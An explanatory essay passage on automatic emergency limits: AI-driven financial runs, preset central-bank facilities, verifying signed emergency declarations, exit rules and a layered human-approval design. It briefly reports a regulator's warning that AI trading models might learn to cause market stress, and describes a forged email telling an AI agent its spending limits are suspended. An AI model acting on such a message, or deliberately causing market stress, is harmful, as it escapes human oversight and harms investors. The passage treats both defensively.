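Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada think officials may become too slow for financial crises as well. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) and related articles, they argue that AI systems will speed up investors' decisions to stay in a market or run. Many of these systems learn from similar data, and each tries to predict what the others will do, so once running looks best, they may all run at once. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

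Central banks usually prefer to judge each crisis as it comes. In September 2022, when falling prices for British government bonds forced pension funds to sell more of them, the Bank of England intervened on the fifth day. Danielsson and Uthemann instead propose standing facilities that lend or buy under preset rules as soon as a measure of stress passes a threshold.

A central bank's promise to buy bonds could prevent a run without the bank having to spend anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fund can sell a bond today for 95 or wait. If other funds stay, the bond will be worth 100, and if they run, it will fetch 70. Waiting is therefore worth 100 − 30*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a run, so the fund should sell if *p* is more than one in six. If the central bank has promised to buy at 90, waiting is worth 100 − 10*p*, and the fund should sell only if *p* is more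 than one in two. Each fund also knows that the others have made the same calculation, which makes a run even less likely.

But prices sometimes fall for good reason. If the bond is really worth 80, the central bank loses 10 on every one it buys at 90. In that case, a fund could also profit by selling a few bonds to push the price below the trigger and then selling the rest at 90. And if investors expect a rescue, they may borrow more and take greater risks. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a badly designed facility would invite such behavior. But they argue that when a public rule assures investors that the worst outcome is impossible, they have less reason to prepare for it by running.

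An automatic facility also commits public money before anyone accountable has looked at the facts. A legislature could approve the rule beforehand with a ceiling on the total, say 10 billion pounds, after which officials would have to decide on any further spending. But software programmed to account for the ceiling might rush to sell before the money ran out, much as traders may before a trading halt.

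Central banks have set up some crisis lending in advance. Since 2021, the US Federal Reserve has had a standing facility that lends cash against government bonds every working day, without anyone declaring an emergency. In January 2025, the Bank of England opened a facility for insurers and pension funds, which sign up in advance so that the Bank can lend to them quickly. But the Bank still decides when to activate it, and does so only for severe trouble in the government bond market.

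In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole system, warned that AI traders might take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said models might learn that stress is profitable and act to cause it. Its main response was to monitor the use of AI and consider later whether new safeguards were needed. In January 2026 a committee of the British parliament called the authorities' approach too passive and asked for AI-specific stress tests.

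The International Monetary Fund suggested in October 2024 that exchanges and regulators review their circuit breakers and margin rules in case AI trading causes sudden crashes. The following month, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the authorities of the largest economies, focused on gaps in data and in supervisors' skills. None of these bodies endorsed rescues that start without a human decision. Their caution is reasonable as long as the evidence for minute-long AI crises is mostly theoretical, but it would be less so if nobody tested how fast officials could respond. In the nickel crisis, the suspension came two hours and 25 minutes after Chamberlain privately concluded that the market was disorderly.

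### How software should check a declaration

When someone declares an emergency, software has to check that the declaration is real. Many public warning systems use a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol, which has separate fields for the sender, the time, the area, the expiry and whether the message is an actual alert or an exercise. A digital signature can show that the message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

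Besides checking a declaration's signature, the software needs a list, prepared by people, of which office may declare which kind of emergency and where. A county sheriff may be entitled to close a road but not to cap air fares. The software also has to compare the message's number and time with earlier ones, or an attacker could record a genuine declaration and send it again next month. It should then check for later messages that update or cancel the declaration.

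A signature proves who sent a message, but the sender may still be wrong. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 came from the right agency through the right system, so checking signatures would not have caught it. One signed message should be enough to freeze fares for ten minutes. But before software sends every car away from a district, it should look for a second, independent source, unless waiting would put people in danger.

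Whether a message asks for a tighter or a looser limit also matters. The traders who contacted Hong Kong were real customers with genuine orders, but that did not justify removing the price band. An AI agent that reads email will receive more dangerous requests of this kind, such as a message claiming that the governor has suspended all spending limits. The agent should treat the message as a claim to check, and it should not be able to remove its own cap. Whoever can remove the cap should confirm the request through a number or channel already on file, never one supplied in the message.

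Two authorities may also issue different orders, but often it is possible to follow both. If a city limits the surge multiplier to 1.5 and the national government limits it to 1.75, a multiplier of 1.5 satisfies both limits. Following the stricter order is not always safe, though. In Australia, a low price cap drove generators out of the electricity market. Other orders are incompatible, such as when one agency orders cars out of a district and another asks them to stay and evacuate residents.

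Companies should find out before an emergency which authority's order prevails if two conflict, and program the software to follow that ranking, so that a model does not have to interpret constitutional law during the emergency. Where the law gives no answer, the software should choose the action that is easiest to reverse, notify both authorities of the conflict and let a person decide.

Silence from an authority is harder to interpret, because the authority may have nothing to declare or its connection may have failed. Engineers distinguish the two with a heartbeat, a short signed message that arrives every minute even when there is no news. If heartbeats continue without a declaration, the software can keep taking the small steps that its own evidence justifies. If they stop, it should try another channel and switch to its prepared fallback for a limited time. The optimizer should not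 gain new powers in either case.

### How an emergency ends

The simplest exit rule is an expiry date. On 28 September 2022, the Bank of England announced that it would buy government bonds until 14 October. Pension funds asked for more time, but the governor, Andrew Bailey, publicly told them they had three days left. The purchases stopped on schedule after a total of 19.3 billion pounds. The deadline made the funds raise cash, but it was also risky, because the Bank had chosen the date before it could know whether they would be ready.

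A cap tied to a condition can follow events more closely than one tied to a date, but it needs a lower threshold for ending than for starting. Suppose a fare cap applies whenever at least 20% of a city has no electricity, and hourly readings are 22, 19, 21, 18 and 21. With a single threshold, the cap switches on or off five times in five hours. If it ends only when the figure falls below 5%, it stays on throughout, but it also lasts longer. If crews restore power to three percent of the city each hour, the cap ends about five hours later than it would with a 20% threshold.

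Neither tool helps if the people in charge can change it. American caps on food-delivery fees show how this happens. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when restaurants could not serve customers indoors, many cities limited the commissions that DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats could charge restaurants. These commissions had often reached 30% of an order. In 2020 New York City capped the delivery charge at 15% and most other charges at 5%.

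New York's cap was set to expire 90 days after the emergency restrictions on restaurants ended. The city council changed that condition, then postponed the expiry, and in August 2021 made the cap permanent. San Francisco made its 15% cap permanent the same summer. The delivery companies sued both cities, arguing among other things that the emergency measures had lasted longer than the emergency. San Francisco loosened its rule in 2022. New York loosened its rule in 2025 by letting restaurants pay up to another 20% for extra services such as marketing.

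Permanent caps may be justified, because a few delivery companies have a good deal of power over small restaurants. But that argument differs from the one that justified acting within days in 2020, so cities should have made a new decision based on new evidence. Politics made this unlikely, because a restaurant owner knows exactly what the cap is worth, while few customers will trace a higher fee to a city ordinance. For example, a restaurant with $20,000 of delivery orders a month saves $3,000 when its commission falls from 30% to 15%. If those are 800 orders of $25 each, the platform can recover the money by adding $3.75 to each order.

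The platforms responded by changing things the caps did not cover. After Jersey City capped commissions at 10%, Uber Eats added $3 to orders there and reduced its delivery area. In *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang compared cities with and without caps and found that independent restaurants, which the caps were meant to help, lost orders and revenue, while chains, which still paid the old commissions, gained. Li and Wang give higher customer fees and heavier promotion of chains as likely reasons.

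Under New York's permanent law, the city's consumer agency was to review the cap every two years. Such a review is useful, but the cap continues if nobody acts on its findings. If a limit instead expires unless renewed, its supporters have to make their case again.

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend after the first time. The president's declaration lasts 21 days. Parliament's lower house can extend it by up to three months with a simple majority (201 of 400 votes), but every later extension needs 60% (240 votes). A court may rule on the declaration and any extension. A rising threshold lets a minority end a limit that most members still want, so it is better suited to powers that are dangerous to keep than to ordinary price caps.

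### Testing a layered design

These pieces can fit together so that the fastest decision-maker starts a limit and a more accountable one has to approve its continuation. One version, with invented times, would look like this:

| Stage | Who decides | How long it can last | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | A published rule | 1 hour | Prepared fallback |
| Confirmed | A trained official or manager on duty | 3 days | The limit ends |
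| Approved | An elected body | 30 days, renewable by vote | The limit ends |

In the nickel crisis, this design would have forced a decision a day earlier. When the static band first stopped trades on Monday morning, the staff in Hong Kong could not have switched it off themselves, and would have had an hour to reach someone with the authority to confirm or widen it. But senior managers watched the market for the rest of that Monday and still left it open, so if they had been called at 2 am, they might have made the same mistake sooner. The second night is a better test of the design, because by then the managers knew that a further price rise could cause defaults. A call when the price reached the band would have given them several hours to act before the peak.

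The first row of the table also has to differ between systems. If nobody answers in the middle of the night, trading in a metal can stay closed until someone does. A fare cap could expire after its hour, because a cap that keeps drivers at home does more harm the longer it lasts. A power grid needs a dispatch rule that runs without anyone's approval.

Repeated short caps could amount to a permanent policy without any one of them coming near the three-day mark. If Kyiv had 25 air-raid alerts in a month and each triggered a four-hour fare cap, fares would be capped for 100 hours. The design should therefore also count the total hours under a cap, and require political approval once they pass, say, 60 in 30 days.

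The middle layer works only if false alarms are rare. A duty manager can examine one automatic cap a day, but the badly tuned detector in the earlier example produced 1,500 a day across 1,000 districts. At that rate, the manager would have less than a minute for each and would soon approve them without looking.

The three-day checkpoint would have helped only a little in Texas, where it would have fallen about 12 hours before the price order ended. Ending the order when the blackouts ended would have removed all 32 disputed hours. The checkpoint would have done more in India, where 107 days of air-fare caps would have needed at least four votes. In Spain, the vote came the day after the only cap had expired, so it settled the future of the power to impose caps but did not affect what anyone paid for a hotel.

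The delivery-fee caps would have passed every stage, because an elected council approved them, extended them and made them permanent. To prevent that, renewal would have to depend on evidence that the original problem still exists, such as figures showing that restaurants still cannot fill their tables. Someone other than the council or the companies would have to publish that evidence. The council could still pass a permanent law on commissions, but only through its ordinary procedure, without the emergency as a reason to hurry.
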